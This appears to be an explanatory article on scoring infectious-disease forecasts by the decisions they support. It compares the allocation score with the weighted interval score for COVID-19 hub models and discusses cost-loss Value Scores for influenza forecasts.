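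Gerding and colleagues repeated the calculation for every budget from 200 to 60,000 in steps of 200. The scores peaked just below 20,000, close to the actual need, and the models' ranking was fairly stable. CU-select stayed first and the population split second under both of their integrated scores, one weighting all these budgets equally and the other concentrating the weight around 15,000. However, some models moved several places. USC-SI_kJalpha was fourth of the 11 methods at 15,000 units and eighth when all budgets counted equally.

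One week is a small sample, and the averages over 13 weeks, for the nine models that submitted every time, look less dramatic.

| Method | Average allocation score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Split by population | 464 | – |
| Hub trained ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Hub baseline | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 112 |
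| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

The Hub ensemble, which averages the quantiles of the models that teams submit, was the only method to beat the population split. The model with the best WIS on 3 January came last on both measures over the whole period.

Gerding and colleagues write that the ranking by allocation score "can vary substantially" from the ranking by WIS, which is true of single weeks. Over 13 weeks, however, the same four models lead on both measures, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.83. A hub choosing a model for allocation by WIS alone would have picked JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, whose forecasts led to an average of 137 more units of avoidable unmet need than the ensemble's.

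The population split did well without using any forecast, which is the more uncomfortable result for forecasters. The period may have favoured it, since Omicron struck most of the country within a few weeks, and a population split would do much worse in a wave confined to one region. The gap between the ensemble and the population split is also small, at 75 units or half a percent of the stock. Scores were highest in late December and late January, when national admissions were close to 15,000, so a few weeks largely determine the averages. Thirteen weeks from a single wave in 2021 and 2022 can't show whether forecasts generally beat population shares, and the teams' models may have improved since.

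### A hypothetical decision, scored afterwards

The allocation of 15,000 units was hypothetical. Gerding and colleagues call the analysis "synthetic" and say the link between admissions and need may be too simple. Not every hospital patient needs a ventilator, so a real application would also need a model of how many do, with its own uncertainty.

The score also assumes that a planner uses only the forecast, whereas officials combine forecasts with recent data, local knowledge and their own judgement. A forecast with a mediocre allocation score could still help them if it contained information they didn't already have, and one with a good score could be redundant. Gerding and colleagues suggest comparing the allocations that experts make with and without the forecast.

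A more technical problem is that the teams didn't know their forecasts would be scored by the allocations they led to. They had submitted 23 quantiles per state, so Gerding and colleagues had to rebuild full distributions, assuming normal tails, before they could compute any allocation. Each rebuilt distribution matches the team's quantiles but may not match what the team believed between or beyond them. Gerding and colleagues show that scoring quantiles in this way after the fact is not proper.

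For example, Town C's forecast has a long tail. An analyst who assumed normal tails would divide 500 units into 163 for Town A and 337 for Town C, instead of 138 and 362, and would score the forecaster on a split the forecaster would not have recommended. The forecaster could then expect a better score by reporting quantiles other than the ones they believe. These differences are largest when τ lies beyond the reported levels. In the quiet weeks before and after the wave, when 15,000 units far exceeded forecast need, τ would have been in the upper tail.

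Announcing the method and the budget in advance makes the score proper again, because forecasters can then choose the quantiles that produce the allocation they want. But those quantiles may mislead other readers. The forecaster in the example could report a median of 138 for Town A and 362 for Town C. These add up to 500, so the analyst would recover exactly the right split, but anyone else who read the forecast would expect Town C to need about 362 units, when its median need is 55.

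Gerding and colleagues prefer to ask teams for their allocations at one or more budgets fixed in advance, along with their usual forecasts. Teams would then still report honest forecasts, and nobody would have to guess at the tails of the distributions. The hub would have to supply software in the programming languages the teams use to calculate the allocations.

### Whether to prepare at all

Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, accept that the allocation score fits the COVID-19 pandemic, when resources were limited, but argue that seasonal influenza presents a different choice. Before the peak, officials must decide whether to prepare for a severe season, for example with a vaccination campaign. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Not preparing costs nothing in a normal season and L in a severe one. Officials should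 therefore prepare when the probability of a severe season exceeds C/L.

This is the newsvendor's rule with a single unit to buy. It depends on the absolute level of the forecast, unlike the division of a fixed stock. Doubling every forecast of need may leave an allocation unchanged, but it will cause officials to prepare for seasons that turn out to be ordinary.

Gerlee and colleagues judge a model by its Value Score,

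VS = (E_b − E_f) / (E_b − E_p),

where E_f is the average expense of officials who follow the forecast, E_b is the expense if they rely on how often seasons were severe in the past, and E_p is the expense with perfect foresight. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means that officials would have done better with the historical frequency.

They applied this to FluSight forecasts of whether the season's peak would exceed 6.6% of outpatient visits, their threshold for a severe season. The historical probability was 0.32. Seven seasons had a usable forecast from the model CU-BMA, and only the 2017 season was severe. The model assigned a probability of 0.545 to 2017, 0.385 to 2015, and less than 0.1 to each of the other five. The table shows the total expense over the seven seasons, in multiples of L.

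| C/L | Following CU-BMA | Following the historical frequency | Perfect foresight | Value Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

When preparing costs 0.6L, neither the model's forecasts nor the historical frequency ever justifies it, so the model adds nothing. CU-BMA's Value Score averaged 0.47 over cost ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. The only other model with a positive average, 0.06, was based on past seasons alone. The worst model averaged −2.60. The Value Score has no lower limit, so a few unfavourable cost ratios can dominate such an average.

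Gerlee and colleagues found no clear relationship between the Value Score and the models' original ranking, which used a logarithmic score. They attribute this partly to how the scores treat errors in opposite directions. If the true distribution is a bell curve, forecasts that are equally far too high and too low have the same expected WIS, but their expected expenses differ by L(C/L − p) when they lead to different decisions. Suppose preparation costs a tenth of L and a severe season has a probability of 0.3. If only the high forecast leads to preparation, it costs 0.1L, while the low forecast costs 0.3L on average.

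Only one of the seven seasons was severe, though, so a model's score depends almost entirely on whether it predicted the severity of 2017. A model could have done that by luck. In the Chalmers University of Technology thesis *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Value of Forecast*, Blomster (2026) examines how the accuracy of influenza forecasts relates to their value in a cost-loss decision, and warns that accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

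The framework of Gerlee and colleagues includes vaccination campaigns among the preparations, and a successful campaign lowers the peak. A correct warning that officials acted on could therefore count as a false alarm. Gerding and colleagues excluded vaccines from their score to avoid this problem.

Other researchers have tried to cover many decisions at once. *From metric to action* (Mills, Irons and colleagues, 2025) combines ideas from weather forecasting, information theory and decision theory to measure what a forecast is worth to different decision-makers. Among forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases, ensembles were often, but not always, the most valuable by this measure. Bilinski (2025) proposes evaluating a forecast by the recommendation it triggers when it crosses a threshold, such as whether to cancel elective surgery during an outbreak. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty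 Quantification* (2026) compares scores with the value of the decisions they are meant to reflect, without fixing one decision parameter, much as the integrated allocation score avoids fixing one budget.

### Forecasting hubs still use the WIS

No live forecasting hub appears to have adopted the allocation score. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) lists the mean absolute error and the WIS as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's two main measures. The UK Health Security Agency sends forecasts of hospital admissions up to 14 days ahead to the National Health Service in England, and *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* scores them by the WIS per head of population.

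There are reasons for this beyond habit. A hub publishes one set of forecasts for many users, and Gerding and colleagues concede that no single score would suit them all. Some users, such as officials who want to keep the public informed, have no decision that a loss function could represent. But allocation is one use of the hubs' forecasts. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, short-term forecasts of new cases helped guide the allocation of medical resources during the pandemic.

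Gerding and colleagues propose adding the allocation score to a hub's existing scores and call for real-time pilot studies. For a US hub, each team would submit 51 extra numbers per budget, one for each state and one for Washington, DC.
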